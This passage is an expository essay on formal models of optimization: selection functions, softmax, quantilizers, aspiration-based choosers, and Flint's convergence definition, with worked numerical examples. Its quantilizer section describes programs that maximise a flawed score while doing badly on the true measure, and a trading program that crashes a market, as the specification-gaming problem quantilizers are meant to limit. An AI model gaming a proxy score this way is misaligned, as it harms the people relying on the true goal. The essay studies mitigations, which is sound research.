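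A defender of argmax can again enlarge the payoff, this time to include the option itself. The second part of *Game Theory without Argmax* concedes that this always works, since no two options then have the same payoff. Nardo concludes that whether an agent is consequentialist depends heavily on which consequences one tracks. Hedges also grants that choosers who care how outcomes come about add no formal expressive power, but he claims they are more convenient. Earning a million dollars is not the same as stealing it, and expressing this in payoffs requires fixing an exchange rate between morality and dollars for the whole game. With selection functions, each player can have a different attitude to theft while the payoffs remain sums of money.

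The case for convenience is weaker for the judge, because a simple rule can supply the payoffs. A vote scores 1 if it matches the winner and 0 if it doesn't. Argmax then accepts the matching votes if there are any, and otherwise accepts every vote, exactly as the fixed-point chooser does. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues object that using payoffs requires ranking all the possible combinations of votes by hand, which is manageable with three judges but slow and error-prone with 20, when there are more than a million combinations. The scoring rule makes that list unnecessary, and one can also use it to make predictions about new contests. The selection function describes the same judge more neatly, because the vote can stay out of the payoff.

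Legal limits on choice are a more ordinary example of the same thing. Nardo distinguishes filtering from constraint. If A is illegal, a filter first applies argmax, which accepts only A, and then removes A, so no options are left. A constraint gives A a payoff of minus infinity before applying argmax, which then accepts B and C. If A and B are both illegal, the constrained chooser accepts C and rejects B, although both score 9.

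### Preferences in the optimizer and facts in the task

If the rule can vary, an agent's preferences can go in more than one place. Nardo gives the example of a robot that maximises either the number of paperclips or the number of happy humans, but an observer doesn't know which. Each option x leads to a future u(x), and a future w contains p(w) paperclips and h(w) happy humans.

On what Nardo calls the subjective account, payoffs are real numbers and the robot's rule is argmax. The observer doesn't know whether the robot's task scores each option x by p(u(x)), the number of paperclips it leads to, or by h(u(x)), the number of happy humans. On the objective account, payoffs are futures and the task is simply u, a physical fact about what each option would bring about. The observer doesn't know whether the robot's rule accepts the options that lead to the most paperclips or the most happy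 humans. Both accounts predict the same choices.

Nardo prefers the objective account partly because it places the differences between agents in the agents themselves. If two robots stand in front of the same machine and one wants paperclips while the other wants happy humans, then on the subjective account they are the same function facing different tasks. A better argument is that the objective account lets an observer study the surroundings to find u, then move the robot to other surroundings and record how its choices change. On the subjective account, the observer can't vary the task independently of the robot, because the task includes the robot's preferences. Nardo accepts that this matters little when everyone already knows the preferences, as with a chess player who wants to checkmate.

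The argument from experiments is a good reason to keep the two things apart, but the experiments are harder than it suggests. If a payoff is the complete future of the world, no two options share a payoff and no payoff ever occurs in two experiments. The observer has to group futures together, perhaps by counting paperclips and ignoring the weather, and this already involves guessing what the robot might care about. The robot may also be wrong about the consequences of its options. Nardo would let the observer find the task either in the physical surroundings or in the robot's model of them. Suppose a robot presses a button because it wrongly expects paperclips. It maximises paperclips if the task is taken from its model, but not if the task is taken from the physical surroundings.

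On the objective account, a utility function is something one may discover about an optimizer. Nardo's definition is that v, a function from payoffs to real numbers, is a utility function of ε if

ε(u) = argmax(v ∘ u) for every task u,

where v ∘ u is the score that gives each option x the number v(u(x)). The same v has to work for every task. The earlier results determine when there is one. With finitely many payoffs and options, and at least three options, a selection function has a utility function exactly when it always accepts something, only payoff counts, it is context-independent, and the resulting choice rule f obeys alpha and beta. With only two options this fails, because no task offers three payoffs at once, and a rule that goes round in a circle, as in Dean's example, would pass both conditions.

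Nardo also lets other rules take the place of argmax in the definition, so that an optimizer can have a utility function relative to satisficing or to better-than-average. The numbers then mean something different for each rule:

- Argmax and the anchored satisficer use only the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves their choices alone.
- A chooser who accepts anything within 1 of the best accepts A, B and C. If all the scores double, B and C are 2 below the best and it accepts only A.
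- A satisficer with a fixed threshold of 8 accepts D after the doubling, because D now scores 8.
- Doubling makes no difference to better-than-average, but raising A's score from 10 to 100 lifts the average to 24.4, and B and C are no longer acceptable.

So we learn little from an optimizer's utility function unless we also know its rule. Nardo thinks such rules may matter for neural networks, which are not maximisers when training begins and may only gradually come to resemble them. This is a conjecture about training, and the definitions don't depend on it.

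### What the type leaves out

Any rule for accepting options has the same type as argmax, including a rule that always accepts B and one that accepts whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Nardo finds it useful that the framework can treat a rock as a degenerate agent. But if every selection function is an optimizer, then so is a rock, and the type doesn't provide the definition that Hubinger and colleagues wanted when they required internal search.

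Extra conditions on the rule don't easily solve this. One possible condition is that an acceptable option must remain acceptable when its own score rises and the other scores stay the same. This excludes the second-best chooser, which rejects B if B's score rises to 11, but it allows the rule that always accepts B. Requiring the rule to respond to the task in some way would exclude that rule too. But a rule that always accepts B, and also accepts A if A scores more than a million, meets both conditions and is still hardly an optimizer.

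Asking how narrow the choice is does not help either. Nardo calls one optimizer more selective than another if, in every task, the options it accepts are among those the other accepts. Argmax is more selective than any anchored satisficer. A more selective rule makes more specific predictions, while a rule that accepts everything fits any behaviour. But the rule that always accepts only B is as selective as possible among rules that accept at least one option in every task.

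Hedges also warns in the thesis that most of the literature on game theory may not carry over from maximisers to selection functions in general, and gives strategic dominance as an example. One option dominates another if it does better whatever the other players do. Checking this means comparing the payoffs of two options across many tasks, one for each thing the others might do. A selection function only separates acceptable options from unacceptable ones within each task, so there is no general way to make the comparison.

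Selection functions also leave three of the seven assumptions largely unchanged. The options are fixed, the task comes from outside, and the result depends on nothing else, so a selection function is barely better than argmax at describing a thermostat.

A process that starts somewhere and improves step by step only partly fits this type. If the five options are in a row in the order B, D, A, E, C, their scores are 9, 4, 10, 0 and 9. A climber keeps moving to its best neighbour as long as that neighbour scores higher than its current position. From D or E it goes to A, but from B or C it never moves. Each starting point gives a selection function that takes the task and returns the option where the climber stops. The function for starting point C accepts C and rejects B, though both score 9, so acceptance doesn't depend on payoff alone. But the five starting points give five different selection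 functions, and the type can't express the climbing they have in common.

The type also does not specify how a selection is computed, or whether it can be. A program that compares every option and a table that lists the answer to every task can implement the same selection function, although using the table involves no search. A perfect chess player also has a well-defined type, whether or not any machine could ever calculate its moves.

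A set of acceptable options doesn't include the probability that the optimizer takes each one. Oliva (2025), in a talk also called *Higher-Order Game Theory*, writes the type more generally as (X → R) → TX, where T can be different constructions on the set of options. If TX is the set of subsets of X, this gives the selection functions described here. If TX is the set of probability distributions over X, the optimizer takes a task and returns a probability for each option.

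## Optimizers that choose by chance

If Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X, an optimizer that chooses by chance has the type

(X → R) → Δ(X)

An optimizer that chooses by chance returns a distribution P, where P(x) is the probability that it takes option x. Argmax fits this type once it has a rule for ties, such as giving each of the best options an equal chance.

### Softmax and Luce's axiom

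Softmax gives each option a probability that grows exponentially with its score:

P(x) = exp(u(x)/T) / Σ exp(u(y)/T), summed over all options y

T is a positive number called the temperature. In the five-option example, A scores 10, B and C score 9, D scores 4 and E scores 0. Only the ratios between the exponentials matter, so at temperature 1 we can give A a weight of 1. B and C then each have a weight of e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, D has e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025, and E has a weight close to 0. Dividing by the total of 1.738 gives A a probability of 57.5%, B and C 21.2% each, D 0.14% and E 0.003%. The average score is 9.57.

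As the temperature falls towards zero, softmax approaches argmax, and as the temperature rises, the five probabilities approach 20% each. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature and raises A's probability to 78.7%. A temperature therefore means little without the unit of the score. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reports an argument by Wilcox that such numbers aren't comparable between situations until the scores are on a common scale.

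In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed an axiom for choices of this kind. Write p(x, M) for the probability of choosing x from menu M, and p(N, M) for the probability of choosing something in N when the menu is M. The axiom, as *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) states it, is

p(x, M) = p(x, N) · p(N, M) whenever x is in N and N is a subset of M.

Choosing from the whole menu is thus like choosing part of it and then choosing within that part. Dividing the equation for x by the one for y cancels p(N, M), so the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. In the example, softmax makes B about 148 times as likely as D, since e⁵ ≈ 148. Removing A raises both probabilities but does not change their ratio.

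Luce proved that if every probability is positive, the axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive weight and its probability is its share of the total weight on the menu. Softmax has this form, but so does a rule that uses the scores as weights, provided they are positive. Softmax follows if the odds between two options must also depend only on the difference between their scores. Each extra point must then multiply an option's weight by the same factor, which makes the weights exponential.

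The standard counterexample to Luce's axiom involves a traveller who is equally likely to go by car or by red bus. Suppose the bus company paints half its buses blue. The traveller doesn't care about colour, so he should still take the car half the time and each colour of bus a quarter of the time. But the axiom requires the odds between car and red bus to stay even, as they were before the painting, so each of the three options gets a probability of one third.

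This violates the assumption that only attainable payoffs count. In the five-option example, softmax obtains a payoff of 9 about 42% of the time because two options lead to it. Adding three more options that score 9 raises that figure to about 65%, although the attainable payoffs are the same.

Softmax probabilities can also come from a chooser that always takes what looks best. Daniel McFadden derived them in 1974 by adding a separate random error to each score and taking the option with the highest sum. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with scale T, each option is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) credits Matějka and McKay with another derivation, in which the chooser incurs a penalty for learning which option is best. If the options look alike beforehand and the penalty depends on how much the chooser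 learns, as measured by mutual information, the choice probabilities are again softmax. Someone who sees only how often each option is chosen can't tell whether the chooser sometimes takes an option with a lower score or always takes the best according to a noisy score.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers for situations where the score leaves out something that matters. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a trading program that maximises its winnings regardless of whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, such as the probability that a human would take each option. It sorts the options by score, keeps the top fraction q of the base probability, and samples from what it kept. With q = 1 it follows γ, and as q approaches zero it approaches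 argmax over the options that γ allows.

Suppose the base distribution gives the five options equal weight, and q is 0.6. A, B and C make up the top 60%, so each gets a probability of 1/3. If A is removed, the base distribution gives the remaining four options 25% each. B and C then make up 50 of the top 60 percentage points and D makes up the other 10, so D's probability is 0.1/0.6 = 1/6.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
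|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, T = 1 | 57.5% | 21.2% | 21.2% | 0.14% | 0.003% |
| Softmax without A | – | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.34% | 0.006% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.6 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Quantilizer without A | – | 41.7% | 41.7% | 16.7% | 0 |

The quantilizer violates Luce's axiom. It picks something other than A from the full menu with probability 2/3, and it picks D with probability 1/6 when A is removed. Under the axiom, it would therefore pick D from the full menu with probability 2/3 × 1/6 = 1/9, but the probability is 0.

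The attraction of the rule is a guarantee about costs that nobody has measured. Sampling from the top fraction q multiplies an option's base probability by at most 1/q, so P(x) ≤ γ(x)/q. Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over the options gives

Σ P(x) · c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(x) · c(x)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base's. If it samples from the top 10%, its expected cost is at most ten times the base's, whatever the cost turns out to be. The expected cost can reach this limit. For example, if A has a hidden cost of 30 and the other options have none, the expected cost is 6 under the equal-weight base and 6/0.6 = 10 under the quantilizer with q = 0.6.

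The same inequality limits how likely a quantilizer is to build a maximiser and let it decide. A common objection to satisficing is that this plan is a very good way to reach a threshold. If the plan has a probability of one in a million under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 adopts it with probability at most one in 100,000.

But the guarantee is only as good as the base, and it holds only if there are no hidden gains. Suppose A has a hidden loss of 1,000 and E a hidden gain of 1,000. Under the equal-weight base these cancel out, but the quantilizer keeps A and drops E, so it loses 333 on average. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a weaker guarantee still holds if hidden gains have an upper limit. If hidden losses are limited but gains are not, either argmax or the base has the best guarantee. If neither is limited,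 only the base has any guarantee.

Repetition also weakens the protection. If a quantilizer with q = 0.5 makes 20 separate decisions, a particular sequence of choices can be up to 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as under the base distribution. This matters if the harm comes from a combination of steps that are harmless one by one, but not if the total harm is the sum of separate harms from each decision, because the factor of two then applies to each one. Quantilizing whole plans instead of single steps restores the factor of two, but requires comparing whole plans.

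Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games, using recordings of human play as the base and giving the programs a flawed score. In all three games, programs trained to maximise that score did well on it but badly on the true measure, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation of the humans in one game, in which a simulated figure hops forward. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the pinball game, the only one where the theory provides a guarantee. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" is therefore too strong. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in 2024, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

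### Aiming at a level

Softmax and quantilizers both favour higher scores. A person who wants a room at 20 degrees does not want it at 30, and a cook who needs ten apples has little use for a thousand. For goals like these, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, among them the mathematician Jobst Heitzig, designed a chooser that tries to bring an expected total into a given range, called its aspiration. For a single decision with one score and a range from l to h, a distribution P is acceptable when

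l ≤ Σ P(x) · u(x) ≤ h

Usually many distributions qualify. To choose one, the algorithm first picks a candidate option by any secondary criterion its designer likes. If the candidate's score misses the aspiration, the algorithm picks a second option whose score lies on the other side of the aspiration. It then chooses randomly between the two, giving the candidate as much probability as the aspiration allows.

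Suppose the chooser in the five-option example aims for an expected score of exactly 8. If the candidate is B, which scores 9, the chooser needs a counterweight that scores below 8. If it uses D, it picks B 80% of the time and D 20%, because 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8. If the candidate is D and the counterweight is A, it picks D a third of the time and A two-thirds. It might also pick A 80% of the time and E 20%.

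None of these mixtures produces a score of 8 on any one occasion, which is a weakness of aiming at an average. The variance of the score is 4 for the mixture of B and D, 8 for A and D, and 16 for A and E. Dima and colleagues suggest low variance as one criterion for picking candidates. Widening the aspiration to between 8 and 9.5 would let the chooser take B every time.

When there are several steps, the algorithm has to pass the aspiration on from one step to the next. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where the expected future total can be anything from 0 to 10, or to one where it can be anything from 10 to 30. Before the outcome is known, the attainable range is 5 to 20. An aspiration of 11 is 40% of the way up that range, so the algorithm sets the next aspiration 40% of the way up the range of whichever state results. That gives 4 in one state and 18 in the other,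 which average to 11. If the aspiration is itself a range, the algorithm shifts it in a similar way and shrinks it where it would not fit.

The chooser must remember its current aspiration, which can differ between two histories that lead to the same state, so the assumption that the path makes no difference no longer holds. The chooser also doesn't need a complete ranking, because an aspiration can cover several quantities at once. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. This instruction limits the numbers of apples and oranges and the cost without specifying how many euros an orange is worth.

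### Random choice as maximisation over distributions

Each of these rules can take an option when a better one is available. But a chooser that takes B today might still be following the best possible distribution by some measure, and for softmax there is such a measure. The entropy of a distribution is

H(P) = −Σ P(x) · ln P(x)

Entropy is 0 when one option is certain and highest when all options are equally likely. Softmax maximises the expected score plus the temperature T times the entropy.

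To prove this, call the softmax distribution S and the sum in its denominator Z. Taking logarithms of the formula gives u(x) = T ln S(x) + T ln Z. For any distribution P, substituting this for the score gives

Σ P(x) · u(x) + T · H(P) = T ln Z − T · Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/S(x))

The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only when P equals S. This follows from applying the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which is an equality only at t = 1, to t = S(x)/P(x). So the left-hand side is highest when P is softmax. In the five-option example, the left-hand side is 9.57 + 0.98 = 10.55 for softmax at temperature 1, 10 for always taking A, and 6.4 + 1.61 = 8.01 for choosing uniformly at random.

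A quantilizer maximises the expected score, but only over distributions that satisfy the cap P(x) ≤ γ(x)/q. If a higher-scoring option is below its cap while a lower-scoring one has positive probability, moving some probability from the lower to the higher raises the expected score. The best distribution therefore gives the highest-scoring option as much probability as its cap allows, then the next, until the total is 1, which is what a quantilizer does. The cost guarantee requires exactly this cap. A guarantee that holds for every cost must hold for a cost of 1 on a single option and 0 elsewhere, and for that cost it reduces to the cap on that option.

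The forum comment *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends drawing N options from the base and taking the best, a simpler procedure that it calls almost as good. This makes no option more than N times as likely as it was under the base, so the cost factor is N. With two draws from the equal-weight base, the average score is 8.4. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 has the same cost factor of two but averages 9.4, one point higher.

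Softmax and quantilizers do not always choose the best option, but they do choose the best distribution over options. This description is more informative than one that redefines outcomes to include the menu, because a single temperature, or a single base distribution and q, has to fit the choices in every task.

Softmax violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, because it ranks an even chance of B or C above either one for certain, like the parent who prefers tossing a coin for the sweet. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) defends the entropy term as the value of making the choice oneself rather than having an outcome imposed. This defence can be tested, since it implies that a chooser facing the five options at temperature 1 should be willing to give up as much as 0.98 points of score to avoid having a machine draw from the same distribution on its behalf. If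 it won't give up anything, the entropy term describes its choices correctly but isn't something it values. A quantilizer doesn't need such a defence, since it ranks distributions only by expected score, but the rule excluding distributions above the cap still needs an explanation.

### Whether aspirations escape

Economists have a general form that covers both rules. In a perturbed utility model, as *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) describes it, the chooser picks the distribution that maximises

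Σ P(x) · u(x) − K(P)

where K is a convex penalty, meaning that the penalty for a blend of two distributions is never more than the same blend of their penalties. Softmax has K = −T · H(P). This penalty gives every option some probability, because its slope becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero. If K is the sum of the squared probabilities instead, the five-option example gives A a probability of 2/3, B and C 1/6 each, and D and E nothing. A quantilizer has a penalty of zero under the cap and infinity above it. Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) uses a softer version, in which the penalty grows with the largest ratio between an option's probability and its base probability.

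With so many possible penalties, it may seem that any random chooser would fit. But if K stays the same when the scores change, raising one option's score can never make that option less likely. Suppose P is best for scores u, and P′ is best for scores u′. Then P does at least as well as P′ under u, and P′ does at least as well as P under u′. Adding the two inequalities cancels the penalties and leaves

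Σ (u′(x) − u(x)) · (P′(x) − P(x)) ≥ 0

If only one score has risen, that option's probability can't have fallen.

An aspiration-based chooser fails this test. Suppose it has two options, scoring 10 and 0, and aims for an expected score of exactly 8. It must pick the better option 80% of the time. If that option's score rises to 16, the chooser must pick it only 50% of the time. Raising the option's score makes it less likely to be picked, so no fixed penalty can reproduce the rule.

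A defender of maximisation can still give a score of 1 to every distribution that meets the aspiration and 0 to all others. Argmax over distributions then returns exactly the acceptable ones. This score makes predictions, because one can write it down from the aspiration alone and apply it to a new task. But it only restates the aspiration and doesn't determine which acceptable distribution the chooser will use. Scoring each distribution by how close its expected score comes to the target adds a prediction about targets that are out of reach. In the five-option example, a chooser that aimed for 12 would take A every time, just like argmax. The algorithm of Dima and colleagues makes no such prediction, because it requires an aspiration that can be met.

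The algorithm also maximises some quantities in its intermediate steps. It gives the freely chosen candidate the highest probability that the aspiration allows. With a single score, it determines the attainable range by finding the plans with the highest and lowest expected totals, although it need not follow either. For side criteria such as avoiding disorder, Dima and colleagues advise against outright maximisation and suggest a softmax over the criteria, which amounts to maximising a weighted score plus entropy. Under Hubinger and colleagues' internal-search definition, such a program contains optimizers even when its overall aim is to reach a level and go no higher.

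## Optimization as the convergence of a physical system

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* treats whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on as one physical system, and examines where that system tends to go. This account needs no separate optimizer and no choice, unlike selection functions and randomised rules, which both need something that receives a task and responds to it.

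Flint gives the definition in words, which translate roughly as follows. A state is a full arrangement of the system's parts, and Fⁿ(s) is the state that the system reaches n moments after starting in s. Choose a set of states G as the target set. Its basin of attraction contains every state from which the system enters G and stays there:

B(G) = { s : Fⁿ(s) is in G for every large enough n }

A system is an optimizing system if it tends to move toward some target set of states, G, from any state in a larger set, called the basin, and keeps moving toward G despite disturbances along the way. Its robustness is the range of disturbances it can withstand, which depends on how many features of the state they can change and by how much. Flint treats "target set" as another name for an attractor, which in dynamical systems theory (the mathematical study of how states change over time) is a set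 that draws in the states around it.

### Four systems that converge

Suppose a thermostat controls a unit that can heat and cool, and every ten minutes the unit closes half the gap between the room's temperature T and 20 degrees:

T_next = T + ½ · (20 − T)

If each step halves the gap between a room's temperature and 20 degrees, a room at 12 degrees goes to 16, 18, 19 and 19.5, and a room at 28 goes to 24, 22, 21 and 20.5. Ten steps divide the gap by 1,024, so a room that starts anywhere between 0 and 40 degrees ends up within 0.02 degrees of 20. If a gust then cools the room to 14, the next two steps take it to 17 and 18.5.

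A steady draught is a different kind of disturbance. If it removes one degree at every step, the room settles at 18 degrees, because at that temperature the unit adds back the degree that the draught removes. The system is still robust to the draught if the target set is 17 to 21 degrees, but not if it is 19 to 21.

A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes without a controller to guide it, and a push only delays it. Outside the valley it would roll somewhere else, and a cube in its place might not roll at all. Adding a robot designed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it. It also makes the system fragile in a new way, because changing a single bit of the robot's memory might disable the robot.

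Flint's numerical example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It looks for the lowest point of (x² − 2)² by gradient descent, which means repeatedly moving the estimate x a little way downhill:

x_next = x − 0.004 · x · (x² − 2)

The estimate starts at 1, moves to 1.004, and rises slowly towards 1.41421. If someone overwrites it with 5 while the program is running, later steps bring it back down, and given enough time the program returns the same answer to the last digit. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that.

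Flint takes the basin to be every number the computer can represent, which is too broad. Any starting estimate from just above 0 to about 15.8 leads to the square root of two. But starting at −5 leads to minus the square root of two, starting at 0 leaves the estimate unchanged because the slope there is zero, and starting at 30 gives about −78 and then numbers of ever larger magnitude. The basin is still far larger than the target set, which contains a single number.

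The last example is a team of people building a house in a sealed chamber, with materials, food, power and a blueprint. The whole system tends towards a state containing a house that matches the blueprint. If someone removes a wall, the builders put up another. The system can't recover if someone scrambles the atoms in the chamber so thoroughly that no builders remain.

Billiard balls bouncing around a table also come to rest, but moving one of them changes where the others stop, so there is no small set of arrangements to which they return. A satellite does not count as an optimizer either, because it follows a new orbit if something nudges it. The essay later gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, an attractor in the form of a loop. This contradicts the earlier analysis, because nearby paths approach a limit cycle, whereas a satellite has no tendency to return to its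 old orbit.

### Doing without a separate optimizer

Flint calls a system dualistic when the optimizer is easy to distinguish from what it optimizes, as when a robot moves a vase. A tree is not dualistic. It grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and even from a stump if someone cuts through the trunk, but no part of it is an optimizer acting on the rest. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it doesn't make an individual tree grow. DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery and the water and energy that the rest of the tree collects, so it isn't a separate optimizer either, though it is a more plausible candidate than natural selection.

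Flint also considers retargetability, which is whether a tiny change to the system would give it a different target set. A few changes to the robot's memory could make it take the vase to another room. Sending the ball somewhere else would require reshaping the valley. The tree is in between, because growing leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells.

This definition covers the thermostat without awkwardness, because the room and the unit converge whether or not the thermostat stores the number 20. Turning the dial to 22 retargets the system. The target set is not always the number on the dial, as the room with the draught shows.

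### Selection and control

The thermostat fit argmax awkwardly because it is a controller. In the terms of Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a controller gets only one run, while a selection process can try many options. *Control vs Selection* compares a heat-seeking missile, which has to steer to its target in a single flight, with an imaginary device that can teleport its user to any point in space and back. The user can look for the target by visiting one place after another, and a bad guess only wastes time.

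The argmax model fits a controller such as a thermostat poorly, even if each possible course of action counts as an option. If a heater can be on or off in each ten-minute period, a day's 144 periods allow 2¹⁴⁴ sequences, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Argmax would return the sequence that keeps the room closest to 20 degrees, but the thermostat carries out only one sequence and gets no information about what the others would have done. The temperatures also depend on the weather, so nobody could write down each sequence's score in the morning. And the options change during the day, because an hour of heating alters what the next hour can achieve.

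A controller's performance is also harder to judge than a selection process's. A selection process has an explicit set of options, so one can compare its output with a randomly chosen option. A controller has to be compared with something that did not happen, and there are several candidates. Suppose the room would fall to 5 degrees with the heater stuck off and rise to 35 with it stuck on. The thermostat looks very effective compared with either. Compared with a heater that switches at random and averages 20 degrees, it only makes the temperature steadier. Demski sees no uniquely correct baseline here, and often no uniquely correct score either, since a controller need not represent one.

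Demski tries several ways to make the distinction exact, and finds exceptions to each:

- Selection might be the kind of optimization with perfect feedback. But chess programs search with rough estimates of how good a position is, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.
- In selection, trying one option might leave the others as good as before. This is also true of a gambler facing several slot machines with fixed odds, who nonetheless has a control problem because every pull costs real money.
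- Selection might be optimization in which only the final result matters. But natural selection tries its variants out in the world, where every one of them counts.

Search and control can also occur inside each other, in chess programs and elsewhere. Engineers use search to design controllers, and an efficient search works partly like a controller. Each evaluation uses computing time that can't be recovered, so the choice of which option to try next matters.

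Flint's definition doesn't need to distinguish the square-root program, which tries one estimate after another, from the thermostat, which gets only one run, because both converge. The definition still relies on hypothetical cases, since a basin consists mostly of states in which the system never starts, but these are easier to check than the actions a controller might have taken. For example, one can test whether a room at 12 degrees is in the basin by cooling it to 12 degrees and waiting to see whether its temperature converges.

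### A solver that takes one step

Some solvers calculate their answer directly instead of improving an estimate step by step. To find the lowest point of (x − 3)², a program can work out that the slope is 2(x − 3), set this to zero, and solve to get x = 3. This is surely still optimization. The standard statement of an optimization problem doesn't involve time, so it would be surprising if solving one always required gradual improvement.

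Defenders answer that the program still runs on a physical computer, and its execution is a trajectory through the computer's possible states. The memory cell reserved for the answer could contain any number before the program runs, and it contains 3 afterwards. The basin is the set of all possible contents of the cell, and the target set contains only the correct one.

By this reasoning, every program with a fixed output would also be an optimizer. A program that writes 7 into a memory cell, whatever the problem, takes the cell from any content to a single one, just as the solver does. But the solver's output depends on the problem in the right way, and a selection function describes this dependence while a basin does not.

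A better reply is to accept that one-step solvers fall outside the definition. If someone changes a number halfway through the algebra, the error carries through to the answer, whereas the square-root program corrects it. The definition requires this ability to recover, but the everyday sense of "optimization" also covers calculations that lack it. Running the one-step solver in a loop still produces an optimizing system, because if someone overwrites the answer, the next pass restores it.

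### Bottle caps, livers and the size of the target

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Daniel Filan argues against definitions under which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap meets this condition by keeping water in the bottle, yet it is not an optimizer. Filan, who credits this example to Demski, finds it less than compelling because one can refuse to call the cap an optimizer on the grounds that "rigid object" is a simpler description. His other example, the liver, is harder to dismiss this way because a liver is complicated. Without it, its owner would earn far less money, but it would be absurd to say that the liver optimizes its owner's bank balance.

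The comparison can also exclude real optimizers, as Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a robot carries a ball to the bottom of a valley while a second robot stands by to carry it if the first breaks down. The ball would have reached the bottom anyway, so the first robot makes no difference to the result, but it is still an optimizer.

Flint's definition handles the pair of robots easily because it applies to the whole system, which a spare robot makes more robust. It excludes the bottle because the basin and the target set are the same set, the arrangements with all the water inside. If a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. Flint replies to the liver example that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star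 does the orbiting.

Filan hoped instead for a definition that would let people inspect a program and tell whether it optimizes without running it. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that he knew of none. Flint's definition can't do this in general, because finding a basin requires working out where the system goes. It also leaves the question about the liver unanswered. That is reasonable if the question is confused, but some questions of this form have clear answers. In the example of the robot and the vase, for instance, the robot is doing the optimizing, and Flint agrees.

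Suppose the bottle's cap let water molecules in but not out. Molecules drifting around the room would eventually hit the cap and get trapped, so the system would move from a large set of arrangements to a smaller one. What matters is therefore how the system behaves when water starts outside the bottle, not which set someone calls the basin.

Flint gives no threshold for how much smaller than the basin the target set has to be. If the basin has a million states and the target set has all but one of them, the system technically moves from a larger set to a smaller one. Flint says that the universe as a whole is either not an optimizing system or an extremely weak one, because it moves towards maximum disorder but nearly all its possible states are already close to maximum disorder. One could object that a process that gets almost everything into its target set has succeeded remarkably well.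 Flint's answer makes more sense if optimization means reaching an unlikely outcome.

When states vary continuously, counting them can't show how small a target set is, because there are as many real numbers between 0 and 0.2 as between 0 and 40. One can compare lengths instead, but the result depends on the choice of variable. The range from 0 to 0.2 degrees is 1/200 of the range from 0 to 40 degrees. If one measures the square of the temperature, the same range takes up 0.04 units out of 1,600, or 1/40,000. Defining the size of a target set therefore requires a measure on the states, and the physics of convergence doesn't automatically provide one. A measure also makes it possible to express optimization in bits.

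Some goals have no target set of a definite size. Flint notes that a person who works to make money has no highest bank balance to aim for, only a gradient along which more is better. Defining the target set as every balance of at least 1 million would count 1 million and 50 million as equal successes and 999,999 as a failure. Argmax also returns nothing when there is no highest score, but the scores still rank 50 million above 1 million.

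### Attractors and agents

In a later review posted with *The ground of optimization*, the reviewer objects that the definition is the standard definition of an attractor and that its clause about disturbances is redundant. A system that stays inside the basin after a disturbance will, by the definition of a basin, still reach the target set, and a system pushed outside the basin has no tendency to do so. Flint had wondered whether mathematicians study attractors that involve only some of a system's dimensions, and the reviewer replies that they routinely do.

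The reviewer is right that the clause is redundant for a single push that changes only the state, such as the gust that cools the room to 14 degrees. A steady draught is different if the state is only the room's temperature, because the draught changes the rule by which the temperature evolves. If the state also includes the weather, the draught is one more starting condition, and the clause is redundant again. So the clause adds something when we describe a system by a few variables, as people nearly always do.

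The reviewer also complains that the definition omits what is distinctive about agents. An agent can steer towards its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, so it has to learn. Without this requirement, bacteria spreading an infection and a climate in runaway warming also count as optimizing systems. Flint did distinguish optimizing systems from agents, and classed trees as optimizing systems but not agents. But Flint doesn't explain what makes an optimizing system an agent, although retargetability may be part of the answer.

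The objection therefore counts against using the definition to identify agents, but not against using it to describe convergence. A thermostat does not learn, and the definition should not require it to. The definition already exists in mathematics, but this is not a defect, because it lets us use the theory of attractors. Flint's contribution is to propose that optimization is this kind of convergence, and that proposal has to be tested against examples.

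### Tests in the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) defines some of Flint's terms exactly in a world simple enough to analyse completely. Conway's Game of Life is an infinite grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules do not distinguish an agent from its surroundings.

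To ask how an object would behave elsewhere, Krakovna and Kumar cut a hole in another board and insert the object. Write c(p) for the board that results from placing a pattern p in a context c. The pattern is robust for a set of boards P within a set of contexts C if

for every c in C, the run that starts from c(p) reaches P.

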